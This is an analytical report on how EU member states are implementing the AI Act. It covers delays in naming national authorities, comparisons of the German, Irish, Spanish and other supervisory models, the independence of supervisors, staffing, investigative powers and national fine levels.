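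People on both sides of the usual argument over regulation were unhappy. Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, objected that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry said companies can't put off compliance until the next parliamentary year and should be able to expect an authority that gives them guidance.

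So the number of countries that can enforce every rule now in force may be lower than ten. The tracker shows whether a country has named its authorities, but finding out whether those authorities have powers over each duty requires reading the national law.

### What a missing authority changes

The ban on emotion recognition at work applies equally to Belgian and Italian employers, and Greek and Italian advertising agencies have the same duty to disclose their deepfakes.

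Without a market surveillance authority, no national official can use the AI Act to inspect, correct or fine companies. If the government hasn't passed its rules on penalties either, a later law probably can't fully fix this. An authority appointed in 2027 could order a company to stop an ongoing breach, but a fine for what the company did in 2026 would conflict with the general principle against retroactive punishment. Companies in late countries may therefore be permanently immune from AI Act fines for breaches during the delay.

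The digital rights group epicenter.works sent an open letter, *Keep AI Act National Implementation On Track*, to the Commission and heads of government. The letter argues that rules already in force, including the prohibitions and the duties on general-purpose models, cannot be enforced without national authorities. This is mostly right about the prohibitions but wrong about the models, which the Commission supervises.

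Other routes fill part of the enforcement gap for the prohibitions. Emotion recognition and facial recognition databases nearly always involve personal data, so a data protection authority can act under data protection law. A person who has suffered harm may also be able to rely on the Act in a civil court. Both routes are weaker for the transparency rules. A company that doesn't tell users they are talking to a chatbot may not breach data protection law, and few people would go to court over it.

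If a member state has no notifying authority, no organisation there can become a notified body under the Act. For now, this has a limited effect on companies that need certificates, because one from a notified body elsewhere in the EU is just as valid. A Croatian maker of medical devices can use a German notified body, if one has capacity. The delay mainly harms local testing companies, which lose business to competitors in countries that set up an authority sooner.

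Some authorities have evidently started work on the rules already in force. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that governments compared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices at the November 2026 meeting of the AI Board, the body of national representatives that advises the Commission. In September 2025, *Portugal is not alone*, an article in the Portuguese business newspaper ECO, reported that only seven countries had appointed a regulator, and that the Board had moved its September meeting to late October because of the delays.

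### Why governments are late

Elections explain part of the delay, most clearly in the case of Denmark's second bill. In Belgium, forming a government was evidently not the only obstacle. The coalition parties agreed in their 2025–2029 programme that the telecoms regulator should be the main authority, but by June 2026 the government still hadn't appointed it.

The choice of legal instrument seems to matter too. Hungary named its authorities by government decree and Ireland by statutory instrument, and both finished in 2025. Luxembourg introduced a bill in parliament in December 2024, well ahead of the deadline, but it had still not passed eighteen months later. A decree is quicker, but it may not be able to give an authority all the powers it needs.

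Some governments also took on a harder task than the Act requires. Poland's bill creates a new commission. The Dutch draft divides the work among ten authorities, two of which share the coordinating role, and the Latvian ministry's report suggests 12 to 14. Each of those bodies has its own ministry, budget and idea of its remit, so the negotiations were probably slow. Stavros Tsiakkouris, an official in Cyprus's digital ministry, defended the variety in a report reprinted by Lexis+: "The institutional structures vary in each country, and we need to respect them." Cyprus gave all the work to one commissioner and is among the countries that have finished.

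The amending regulation may have prolonged the delays, but it can't explain why countries missed the original deadline. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in November 2025, more than three months after governments should have finished, and it did not propose to delay the bans already in force. The same report notes that the postponement would give governments more time to prepare, and ministers may also have held back bills that might need rewriting within months.

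Many governments are routinely late in naming authorities under EU law, and this probably explains more of the delay than any of these factors. Agence Europe reported that the Commission sent formal letters to 18 member states for failing to appoint an authority under the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing that has applied since September 2023. Fourteen of those 18 were also incomplete on the AI Act in June 2026, compared with four of the nine other member states. There would be less reason to expect the same countries to be late both times if the main cause were the amendment or a difficulty unique to regulating AI.

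### Has the Commission taken action?

The Commission warns on its own list that it may open an infringement procedure against a country that fails to designate a market surveillance authority. No such case over the AI Act appears in the Future of Life Institute's tracker of June 2026 or in Cabas Arráiz's survey of September. Neither source is meant to record infringement cases, so this is weak evidence that there are none. Readers can check the Commission's public register of infringement decisions.

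The first step is a letter of formal notice, which gives the government two months to reply. A reasoned opinion can follow before the case goes to court.

The time it takes the Commission to send a first letter varies widely. Under the Digital Services Act, countries had to designate a national coordinator by 17 February 2024, and the Commission wrote to six of them on 24 April, less than ten weeks later. Agence Europe reported that three of the six had named a coordinator but had not given it the necessary powers, so the Commission does not treat naming a coordinator as full compliance, which would be an awkward precedent for Denmark.

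Other cases took far longer. In its July 2026 package of decisions, the European Commission (2026) wrote to Spain, France and Latvia for not notifying all their national measures, including those on penalties, under a regulation on the digital resilience of banks and insurers. The notifications were eighteen months late. In November it opened cases against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over missing authorities under the EU's deforestation law, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). The deadline for those authorities had been 30 December 2023, almost three years earlier.

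By December 2026, the AI Act deadline was sixteen months past, well within that range. The Commission may also find it awkward to pursue governments for a delay that helped justify postponing the high-risk rules.

Member states tend to act after the Commission writes to them. In January 2026 it wrote to 20 countries that had not put a directive on intelligent transport systems into national law, and by July half of them had notified the Commission of their measures.

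## How do the national systems differ?

In Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland, one body leads AI supervision. In Ireland, Finland and the Netherlands, many existing regulators share the work, and one or two bodies coordinate them. The two models differ less in practice than on paper, because even countries with a lead body normally leave regulated products and banks to their existing supervisors. Countries differ more in who supervises everything else, including hiring software, and in how much influence ministers keep.

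The table below uses the laws themselves for Germany and Ireland. These are the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), from the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt), and the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), from the Irish parliament (Oireachtas). The table uses the Future of Life Institute's June 2026 tracker for the other five countries, so it may miss later changes to the Spanish, Polish and Dutch drafts.

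| Country | Who supervises AI systems | Who coordinates or acts as contact point | Who approves the certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur by default; product, financial and state authorities in their own fields | Bundesnetzagentur | Product authorities; for biometric systems, the federal cybersecurity office for now |
| Spain | AESIA, the AI supervisory agency, with sector authorities | AESIA | A government directorate for AI (proposed) |
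| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) | ACN | Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) |
| Poland (bill) | New Commission on Development and Safety of AI | The same commission | Minister of Digitalisation |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies | AI Office of Ireland | Two ministers, the medicines regulator and the telecoms regulator |
| Finland | Existing product and sector regulators | Traficom, the transport and communications agency | Two ministries, Traficom and the Medicines Agency |
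| Netherlands (draft) | Ten sector regulators | Data protection authority and digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI), with the RDI as contact point | The same ten regulators |

### Germany

Germany's implementing law, the KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for every AI system that the law does not assign to another authority. Hiring and education software therefore falls to an agency that traditionally regulates electricity, gas, telecoms, post and railways. The agency did not become a notifying authority, although observers had expected this in June.

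The exceptions are large. Authorities that already inspect toys, lifts or medical devices also check the AI in them. BaFin, the financial supervisor, supervises AI systems directly connected with regulated financial business. So a bank answers to BaFin for its credit-scoring tool. On a natural reading, it answers to the Bundesnetzagentur for its CV-ranking tool, because recruiting staff is not a financial service. Each of the 16 federal states chooses its own authority to supervise the AI that state bodies use, and the AI that media companies use in journalism or advertising.

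The law creates a separate AI market surveillance chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur for AI in policing, migration, the courts and elections. Its three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents. They decide by majority, may not take instructions from anyone, and must report to the Bundestag every year. The chamber will oversee less of German policing than its remit suggests, because most police officers in Germany work for a state and the exception for state bodies takes precedence. That leaves the chamber mainly with federal bodies, such as the Federal Police, and with companies that sell AI systems for these areas. It also may not review individual decisions to use facial recognition.

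A coordination centre, also at the Bundesnetzagentur, helps other authorities with difficult decisions if they ask. It works towards common answers to legal questions that arise in several sectors, and can set up a committee of federal and state authorities to do so, but it can't impose an answer. The German digital industry association BVDW warned in its *Position zur nationalen Durchfuehrung der KI Verordnung* (2026) that without a binding mechanism, authorities would come to apply the rules differently, which would especially hurt small firms. It wanted the centre to make public decisions binding on every authority, but the Bundestag did not adopt the idea.

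When it is unclear whether a system is lawful, the authority for that field decides. A public body that doesn't know whether its software is high-risk can ask the Bundesnetzagentur for advice on the specific case if the responsible ministry has agreed to cover the cost. The agency then publishes its main reasons. Companies get general guidance and an online tool that gives a first estimate of a system's risk level (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

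The federal government must evaluate this structure within 18 months, by late January 2028. By then, the rules for hiring, policing and the other Annex III uses will have applied for less than two months, so there will be little evidence of how well the structure handles them. A fuller evaluation must follow by July 2029.

### Spain, Italy and Poland

Spain founded its AI agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act. AESIA is the contact point and a market surveillance authority, while other regulators supervise AI in their own sectors. Poland's bill would also create a dedicated AI body. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2024), a German foundation, advised against a new authority in Germany because building one would take too long and weaken supervision in the important early phase. Spain largely avoided this problem by starting early, but Poland still faces it because its bill was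 still in parliament in June 2026.

Italy divides the work by function. ACN, the cybersecurity agency, checks systems on the market, while AgID, the digital agency, approves the organisations that certify them. Under the Dutch draft, the same regulator would approve a certifier and later inspect the products that certifier had certified. The Italian separation has an advantage here, because a regulator may be reluctant to find fault with the work of a certifier it approved.

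ACN should be good at judging whether an attacker could manipulate an AI system. It seems to have less experience judging whether a CV-ranking tool treats older applicants fairly, and most of Annex III raises questions of that kind.

### Ireland, Finland and the Netherlands

Ireland's 15 bodies include the central bank, the railway regulator, the health service and the Workplace Relations Commission, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. Each supervises AI and decides doubtful cases in its own field. The new AI Office of Ireland, which is separate from the European Commission's AI Office, coordinates them. It runs a forum for exchanging information, gives them access to technical and legal experts, supports joint investigations and keeps a national register of AI incidents.

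The Irish Act also lets two authorities whose responsibilities overlap sign a cooperation agreement, under which one can stand aside while the other handles a matter. They must publish the agreement. Police, tax officials and fundamental-rights authorities can join such agreements too. But if two regulators both want a case, or neither does, the AI Office has no power to assign it.

For a while it was unclear whether the Office could lawfully be Ireland's contact point. The AI Act requires the contact point to be a market surveillance authority, and William Fry's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* noted that an earlier draft of the bill had given the Office this status but the bill itself did not. The minister promised to restore it through secondary legislation before August, according to Matheson's *A deep dive into the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*. The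 Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* then designated further authorities, presumably including the Office.

Finland enforces the AI Act through existing regulators rather than a new body. The Energy Authority, the Medicines Agency and others supervise AI in their own fields, and Traficom handles contact with Brussels. An energy company therefore deals with an inspector who already knows its plant but may not know much about machine learning.

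The Dutch draft gives the coordinating role to two regulators, the data protection authority and the RDI, which had earlier published joint recommendations on integrated supervision. The pairing makes some sense, since the first knows about rights and the second about technical infrastructure, but the two could disagree.

### A faulty hiring tool in two countries

Suppose that in 2028 a software company launches a CV-ranking tool built on a licensed language model and sells it to a haulage firm. The tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment history and so rejects many mothers. Because the model comes from another company, a national authority supervises the tool.

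In Germany, a rejected job applicant can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which takes complaints about any part of the Act. No other authority is responsible for AI used in hiring, so the agency handles the case itself. If the complaint also concerns a fundamental-rights authority, the agency must forward it to that authority. It must also involve the data protection authorities if the case affects their field. The agency's staff can demand documents and inspect the software remotely through a programming interface.

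If the tool breaks the rules, the Bundesnetzagentur can order the company to correct it and can impose a fine itself. If the company contests the fine in court, the public prosecutor can drop the case only if the agency agrees. The haulage firm faces a separate fine of up to €50,000 if it fails to give the applicant the explanation the Act requires of the tool's role in the decision.

If a city council buys the same tool, the state's authority is responsible for the council's use of it, while the Bundesnetzagentur remains responsible for the haulage firm's. The two authorities could disagree about whether the ranking is unlawful, and the coordination centre could only try to persuade them. The council could not be fined, because the German law exempts public bodies. In Ireland, a public body can be fined up to €1 million.

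An Irish applicant can complain either to the AI Office of Ireland or directly to a regulator. The Office makes an initial assessment and would probably send the complaint to the Workplace Relations Commission, informing her in writing. The Commission is a natural choice because it already hears discrimination complaints under employment law. The government announced the Commission's role in September 2025, but Matheson's *Ireland adopts distributed model for AI oversight* explained that five of the 15 bodies, including the Commission, still needed an amending instrument before their roles became formal. The 2026 regulations have probably settled this.

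The Commission assesses the complaint itself and may dismiss it as trivial, pass it on, investigate, or do nothing. If its officers suspect a breach, they can order the company to remedy it. If they see a risk to fundamental rights, they can prohibit the tool.

Imposing a fine takes longer. The officer first notifies the company of the suspected breach and considers its reply, then refers the case to an independent adjudicator with the Commission's consent. The AI Office assigns adjudicators from a register in numerical order, so that nobody can choose a sympathetic one. The adjudicator decides whether the company broke the law and how much it should pay, and the Commission can adopt or refuse that finding. The company then has 28 days to appeal to the High Court. If it doesn't, the Commission must ask the court to confirm the fine.

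Ireland protects the accused company better, because the people who investigate do not set the fine. Germany is probably quicker, because one agency takes the complaint, investigates and imposes the fine, and a court gets involved only if the company objects. But the Irish regulator knows far more about workplaces than the German agency does. Neither system will be properly tested on hiring tools until the high-risk rules apply.

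### How far ministers can interfere

The AI Act requires authorities to be independent, but not all of them have to be outside the government. In Hungary, the Minister for Enterprise Development is both the market surveillance authority and the contact point. A minister responsible for helping companies grow has an obvious reason to enforce the Act leniently, and would have to act against cabinet colleagues if another ministry used an unlawful system.

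Other countries give ministers part of the work. Ireland's 15 bodies include two ministers, two Finnish ministries approve certifiers, and Poland's digital minister would do the same. In Hungary, however, a minister is the only market surveillance authority the tracker lists. This is a particular problem for AI in policing, migration and the courts, because the supervisor there must be as independent as a data protection authority, and it is hard to see how a minister could be.

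Italy may have a milder version of the same difficulty, because ACN works under the prime minister's office. The Bertelsmann Stiftung ruled out Germany's federal cybersecurity office as an AI supervisor because it lacked the independence the Act requires. That judgment doesn't necessarily apply to ACN, which has a different statute, but Italy will have to settle whether ACN is independent enough before it supervises police systems. Spain's AESIA is an autonomous agency attached to the digital ministry, so it has some distance from the minister but is not a separate institution like a data protection authority.

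In Germany, the explicit ban on instructions covers only the chamber. Only the AI Act's general independence requirement protects the rest of the Bundesnetzagentur's AI work. The chamber's independence is also a little artificial, because its three members also run the agency, which answers to federal ministries in much of its other work.

The weakest point in the German law is its supervision of federal tax authorities. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that one of them is using AI unlawfully, it may use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. The Bundesnetzagentur can set a deadline, but if there is no agreement by then, responsibility for the case passes to the ministry. The ministry can therefore take over an investigation of its own tax administration by refusing to agree. Tax systems may not often be high-risk, but the provision covers any breach of the Act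 and is hard to reconcile with independent supervision.

Before German authorities act against a public body, they must also let the ministry or office that supervises it comment. They can skip this step in an emergency, unless the body is a law enforcement authority such as a police force.

Ireland's AI Office is independent by law, but the minister appoints the seven members of its board and may remove them for reasons such as misconduct or a conflict of interest. The minister normally chooses board members from a list drawn up by the Public Appointments Service, but could choose the first board and the first chief executive without that procedure. Paul Byrne was appointed chief executive in July 2026, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026).

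The minister may also direct the Office to follow government policy on AI. The Act excludes the most sensitive areas from this power, namely fines, coordination between regulators, their joint investigations and their access to experts. The power therefore mostly covers promotion, public information and advice, and the minister must put each direction before parliament. A more troubling restriction is that the chief executive may not question the merits of government policy when he appears before a parliamentary committee on the Office's general work. The official best placed to know whether Ireland's policy on advanced AI was badly wrong could not tell the committee that it was.

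In Ireland, many regulators share the work, so a minister who wanted to protect a company would have to influence the one responsible for it, and some of these regulators have long been independent by law. This is an advantage of the Irish model over the Hungarian one, but Ireland would have it even without an AI Office.

### Data protection authorities

The Act appoints the European Data Protection Supervisor as market surveillance authority for EU institutions. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who holds that office, recalled that many early commentators took this as a hint to national governments to appoint their own data protection authorities. Governments often chose differently. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026) attributed this mainly to the scope of the market that national authorities have to supervise.

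The Act leaves countries less choice over who supervises border management, justice and some police systems. They must appoint either their data protection authority or another body that is equally independent. Germany chose another body, which is why its law includes an "independent" chamber. The study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, which compared 14 national designs as of July 2025, found that data protection authorities usually had some role in market surveillance but that some countries left them out.

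The role of data protection authorities varies widely. Luxembourg's bill would make its authority the main supervisor of AI. The Dutch authority would share the coordinating role, and the Irish authority is one of the 15 bodies. In Germany, data protection authorities must be consulted on cases that concern them, but the KI-MIG itself gives them no AI systems to supervise. In Hungary, the authority appears only on the list of bodies that protect fundamental rights.

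Data protection authorities have good reasons to object to a secondary role. They already meet the independence requirement, so governments don't need to create a chamber for them, and they have years of experience with police databases. Sombetzki (2026), in a statement to the Bundestag, welcomed a central contact point at the Bundesnetzagentur but had reservations about also giving its chamber supervisory work. Wiewiórowski complained more diplomatically, insisting that data protection authorities remain regulators of AI whatever governments decide and calling for closer cooperation among them.

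He is right that they lose less than it might seem, because they keep their powers over personal data and could investigate the haulage firm's hiring tool in either country. Without a role under the AI Act, though, they could not enforce its product rules, such as those on risk management or robustness. Companies may also have to explain the same tool to two authorities that ask different questions.

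The difficulty remains even when one authority has both jobs. Wiewiórowski has created a separate unit for the AI Act and is considering new procedural rules, because information his staff obtain in one role is not always available to them in the other.

### What fundamental-rights authorities can do

Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies, ombudsmen and similar institutions depend on the market surveillance authority for documents and technical tests. That authority must also tell them about serious incidents that affect fundamental rights.

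National laws affect how useful these rights are. In Ireland, a fundamental-rights authority must give reasons for requesting a test. The market surveillance authority considers the request and says what it proposes to do. It must organise the test if it concludes that one is necessary, so in effect it decides whether the test happens. An equality body that suspects the hiring tool of discrimination could hardly test it without the Workplace Relations Commission's cooperation.

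President Connolly signed the Irish Act on 21 July 2026, and parts of it went out of date six days later, when the EU's amendment took effect. The Act still requires a fundamental-rights authority to tell the market surveillance authority when it requests documents, which is pointless now that the request itself goes to the market surveillance authority. It also describes the fundamental-rights authorities' powers as limited to Annex III systems, although the EU has removed that limit. EU law prevails, so the authorities' actual powers are unaffected, but an official who consults only the Irish text will get them wrong. According to Matheson, the minister has announced a second law for autumn 2026 to make the necessary changes.

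Ireland's list of nine fundamental rights authorities is broader than the term suggests. It includes the human rights commission and the children's ombudsman, but also the electoral commission and the Environmental Protection Agency. The data protection and media regulators are on the list too. Both are also market surveillance authorities, so when either needs documents about a system in its own field, it would in principle have to request them from itself.

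Germany's law, by contrast, connects these bodies to the complaints procedure. The Bundesnetzagentur forwards them complaints that fall within their remit. When a case concerns both them and the market surveillance authorities, each side must tell the other what it intends to do. A German equality body may therefore learn about a faulty system from a complaint it would not otherwise have seen.

### Who looks after severe risk?

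Neither the German nor the Irish law gives an authority the task of preventing severe harm from advanced AI, for example by testing models for dangerous capabilities or preparing for a loss of control. The German law, the KI-MIG, covers AI systems but not models. The Future of Life Institute lists no such task for the other five countries. Its entries are short, so this is not conclusive, but the institute works on these risks and would probably have mentioned one.

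Some national provisions partly cover the monitoring of advanced AI. In Germany, the federal cybersecurity office must alert the responsible authority when it suspects that a high-risk system fails the Act's security requirements. German authorities can also call on the EU's scientific panel, up to 60 independent experts who warn the Commission about systemic risks from general-purpose models. Ireland's AI Office must register serious incidents with high-risk systems, so it could notice a pattern that no single regulator would see. The Irish minister may also give the Office further tasks by order if they are connected with its existing ones, which might be enough to allow some monitoring of advanced AI without a new law.

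Poland's planned commission has "safety" in its name, but most likely in the sense used in product law. Among the lead bodies in the seven countries, Italy's ACN is probably the closest to AI safety, because it deals mainly with cyberattacks.

### One authority or many?

German business groups mostly argued for concentrating supervision. Kilian (2026), who assessed the bill for the Bundestag from a business perspective, welcomed the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur, arguing that effective enforcement needs equally intensive supervision throughout the country. DIHK (2026), the umbrella organisation of the chambers of commerce, found the planned supervisory structure partly opaque.

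The federal states also wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to do more. The Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) records their chamber's request that the agency supervise AI in regulated products as well. Another Bundesrat paper proposed temporarily giving the federal level a further part of the work, to pool expertise and avoid building parallel structures in the states that might prove unnecessary. States rarely volunteer to hand over powers, so this suggests that they doubted whether 16 separate AI supervisors could find enough specialists. The final law left responsibility for both areas unchanged, although each state may delegate its part to the Bundesnetzagentur.

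The Bundesnetzagentur defends what it calls a hybrid approach, arguing that the authority with the most relevant expertise should supervise and that companies should keep their existing contacts. This argument is convincing for medical devices, because their makers need approval from medical regulators anyway, and a separate AI inspector would have to learn a good deal of medicine to judge whether an error rate is acceptable. It is less convincing for hiring or education software, which had no product regulator before the AI Act.

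If regulators mostly struggle to find out what a model is doing, a country should put its few AI specialists in one place. If they mostly struggle to judge whether a result is acceptable in a hospital or workplace, sector regulators should decide. The hiring case involves both problems, because somebody has to discover that the tool penalises career gaps and somebody has to know when an employer may lawfully consider them. Germany and Ireland try to combine the two kinds of knowledge by offering sector regulators help from a central pool of experts. This seems sensible, but in both countries a regulator may ignore the advice.

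Published classifications usually sort countries by how many authorities they have. The Future of Life Institute contrasts Cyprus, where one commissioner does everything, with decentralised Finland. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most of the 14 designs it studied had many market surveillance authorities but centralised the approval of certifiers, which is the job of notifying authorities. It also found that governments preferred existing institutions to new ones. The finding about certifiers holds less well now, since Ireland and Finland have four notifying authorities each, Slovenia has five, and the Dutch draft provides for ten. Part of the difference arises because the study left out product authorities whose role was merely extended to AI. The study also included unofficial drafts for Bulgaria and Germany.

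The type of body a government chooses as its lead may be more informative than the number of bodies. The table below sorts the 27 countries by their main supervisor or contact point, whether appointed, proposed or expected.

| Type of lead body | Countries |
|---|---|
| Communications regulator | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Digital agency or inspectorate | Denmark, Malta, Netherlands, Slovakia |
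| Body created for AI | Ireland, Poland, Spain |
| Consumer protection authority | France, Latvia |
| Data protection authority | Luxembourg |
| Cybersecurity agency | Italy |
| Minister | Hungary |
| Not yet settled | Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Ten governments have put a communications regulator in charge, and Austria, whose broadcasting and telecoms regulator hosts its AI service desk, may become the eleventh. The choice is understandable because these regulators employ engineers, are used to inspecting large companies, and already have some protection from ministers under EU telecoms law. But most of the uses in Annex III concern people's jobs, schooling, benefits or treatment by the police, and telecoms regulators have had little reason to learn about these areas. They will need help from equality bodies, labour inspectors and data protection authorities.

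## Can national authorities enforce the Act, and what have they done so far?

As of early December 2026, no reliable public source documents a national authority imposing a fine or formal order under the AI Act. No complete public register of such decisions exists, so a minor case may have gone unnoticed. But the first bans have applied for almost two years, and a large fine would have made the news.

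The main reason is probably that national authorities received their full powers only in August 2026. Some also have few specialists, or can't fine anyone until their parliament passes a law. Those problems matter more in the long run, since the high-risk rules will bring far more work from December 2027.

### Who does the work?

Article 70 of the AI Act sets no minimum number of staff, so the main check on resources is a report that each government sends the Commission every two years, assessing whether its authorities have enough money and staff. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives and can make recommendations. Article 70 does not require the reports to be published, which makes it hard to compare countries. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the Annex III rules apply, which leaves little time to hire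 staff if a report shows a shortage.

Headcounts are a better guide to enforcement capacity than budgets, because an authority can take more than a year to hire staff once it has the money. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has had longer to recruit than most, since the government founded it in 2023. Its first employees started in the summer of 2024, and a year later it had around 30, according to AESIA (2025).

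In March 2025 the agency advertised 19 permanent posts. Fifteen months later, on 1 July 2026, it named only 15 successful candidates. AESIA's *Resolución de la Dirección* (2026) lists three specialists in information technology for AI and one in mathematics for AI. Eight people won general graduate posts, some of which may also have gone to engineers. The other three will work on innovation, communications and institutional relations.

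Adding the 15 to the earlier 30 gives about 45 people. The true figure could be lower if some of the 15 already worked there on other contracts, or higher if the agency recruited civil servants separately. Four of the advertised posts apparently stayed empty. A private employer can usually hire an engineer in weeks, so a public agency that needs fifteen months will lose many good candidates before it makes an offer.

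Spain's AI bill, the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, 2026), reserves inspection powers for career civil servants and others with the legal status of a public authority. The 15 recruits are employees under labour law, so on a natural reading of the bill, most of them could analyse a company's software but not lead an inspection of its offices.

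The unit of the European Commission's AI Office that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). AESIA has a similar number in total. The Commission's unit deals with a small number of labs, whose models are extremely hard to evaluate, while AESIA will deal with a large number of ordinary companies and public bodies. Only some of AESIA's staff will carry out investigations, because the agency also promotes AI and answers questions from the public. By August 2025 it had taken part in more than a hundred events.

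In countries where many regulators share the work, even an accurate headcount would be hard to interpret. An Irish railway inspector who spends one day a month on AI counts as staff under the Act, just as a full-time machine-learning engineer does. A government could therefore report a large total without having anyone who can test a model. The number of full-time technical staff who can work on AI cases in any sector would be a more useful figure.

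Fundamental rights assessments will also add to the authorities' workload. From 2 December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems, such as public bodies and banks that score people's credit, must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it, then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027 and plans an automated tool for them. The tool will make the assessments easier to submit but won't remove the work of reading them.

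Some of the authorities that will take on this work are already busy. Under the Spanish bill, the data protection authority, the AEPD, would supervise AI used in border management and biometric identification. Its annual report, *Memoria 2025* (AEPD), describes how AI and the growing number of EU regulations are widening its range of work. A summary of the report by the consultancy BDO describes growing pressure from complaints and a record volume of penalties. An authority in that position can take on AI cases only by hiring more people or neglecting other complaints.

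The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees AI in the EU's own institutions, is a more encouraging example. Its head, Wiewiórowski, moved officers from other units into the AI team and recruited more with budget help from the European Parliament. His office then asked the institutions to list systems that might be high-risk, and found that most were used in employment or in security and justice. Answering was voluntary, so institutions may have left out systems they preferred not to disclose. Even so, a small team learned where to look before the rules applied, and a national authority could survey ministries and councils in the same way at little cost.

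### Can they borrow expertise?

The Act offers national authorities several kinds of help. They can ask the EU's scientific panel of independent experts for support, though their government may have to pay for it. The Commission must designate at least one EU testing facility, which can test AI systems for national authorities and give them technical advice. Authorities can also propose joint investigations with each other or with the Commission, which the AI Office coordinates. These investigations are for high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more countries, so they will be of little use before the high-risk rules apply.

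This help should be most valuable for rare and difficult questions. If a Maltese authority needs to know whether an attacker can manipulate a medical AI system, it makes sense to ask a specialist laboratory elsewhere instead of building one. But no panel can read 200 complaints a month, and an authority needs some expertise of its own to ask a useful question and understand the answer, so a country with two good engineers will probably gain much more from the scientific panel than a country with none.

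Spain's bill also lets AESIA assist other Spanish authorities under formal agreements. If the authority for a regulated product, such as a machine or a lift, reports that it lacks the means to supervise the AI in it, AESIA can temporarily take over that supervision. This is a sensible backup for a small product regulator, but it could leave AESIA with the hardest cases from every sector and no additional staff.

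The Spanish bill could reduce what authorities spend on technical tests. Under the bill, an authority can have a specialised laboratory test a system, and the provider pays if the test establishes a breach. The authority still pays if the system passes, so it has a financial reason to test only systems it already strongly suspects of a breach.

### What an authority may do

Most of the investigative powers come from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which inspectors already use for products such as toys and machines. The AI Act extends them to AI systems and adds some of its own. An authority that suspected a CV-ranking tool of rejecting mothers in 2028 could:

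- demand technical documentation and information about suppliers and customers
- inspect the provider's premises, without warning if necessary
- obtain the product under a cover identity and test it or take it apart
- get access to the data that the provider used to train, validate and test the tool, including remotely
- demand the source code, if it needs the code to judge whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements and has exhausted other methods or found them insufficient
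- order the provider to correct the tool, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers

When a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, the authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days for correcting it. If the provider does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. It can also challenge a provider that wrongly classified its system as not high-risk. This power will matter a lot because providers classify their own systems.

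Source code reveals less than its place near the end of the list suggests. In older software, an engineer could read the code and find the rule that penalised a gap in employment. In a tool built on a language model, most of the behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that nobody can read in this way. The code around the model may contain little more than instructions and a few filters. An inspector would be more likely to find discrimination by submitting thousands of CVs that differ only in the career gap and comparing the rankings. This doesn't require source code, but it does require access to a working system and somebody who understands statistics.

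The explicit rights to training data and source code apply only to high-risk systems, so authorities can make little use of them before December 2027. For the bans and transparency duties, they rely mainly on the general powers, which are often enough. For example, an official can check whether a shop's chatbot identifies itself as a machine by opening a conversation with it.

The ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material is much harder to check. The obvious way to test an image generator's safeguards is to ask it for such material several times, but producing the material is a crime, so an inspector would need clear legal permission. Without it, an authority must rely on the provider's own safety tests, on cases the police already have, or on prompts that test the safeguards without producing anything illegal. An authority with none of these options could find the ban nearly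 impossible to enforce against anyone except the most blatant offenders.

In urgent situations, the Spanish bill would let an authority take temporary measures before it opens a case. These could last up to three months and include stopping a system from reaching the market, having it disabled or warning the public. For AI that manages critical infrastructure, the authority would first have to consult the national centre responsible for protecting that infrastructure. This is reasonable, since disconnecting a faulty system from a power grid could do more harm than the fault, but it will delay the response in an emergency.

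### How large the fines can be

For larger companies, the Act caps fines at 7% of worldwide turnover for a forbidden practice, 3% for most other breaches and 1% for misleading an authority, or at a fixed sum if that is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the 7% cap applies to breaches of the new ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images, while the 3% cap applies to a provider that doesn't mark its system's output as artificial.

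Countries do not all plan to use these ceilings in full. The Spanish bill has four levels:

| Type of breach in the Spanish bill | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Forbidden practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Failure to report a serious incident | €15 million or 3% |
| Most breaches of the high-risk rules, the more important transparency breaches, misleading an authority | €7.5 million or 1% |
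| Minor breaches, including failure to supply requested information | €500,000 or 0.5% |

A company with a turnover of €2 billion that sells a hiring tool that fails the high-risk requirements could be fined up to €60 million under the Act's ceiling, but only up to €20 million in Spain. The Spanish government maintains that its limits fit those in the Act. None exceeds them, but it is less clear that a country may set a lower ceiling for a whole class of breaches. The Act leaves penalties to national law but specifies which maximum applies to which breaches, and a €20 million ceiling would probably deter a company less than a €60 million one.

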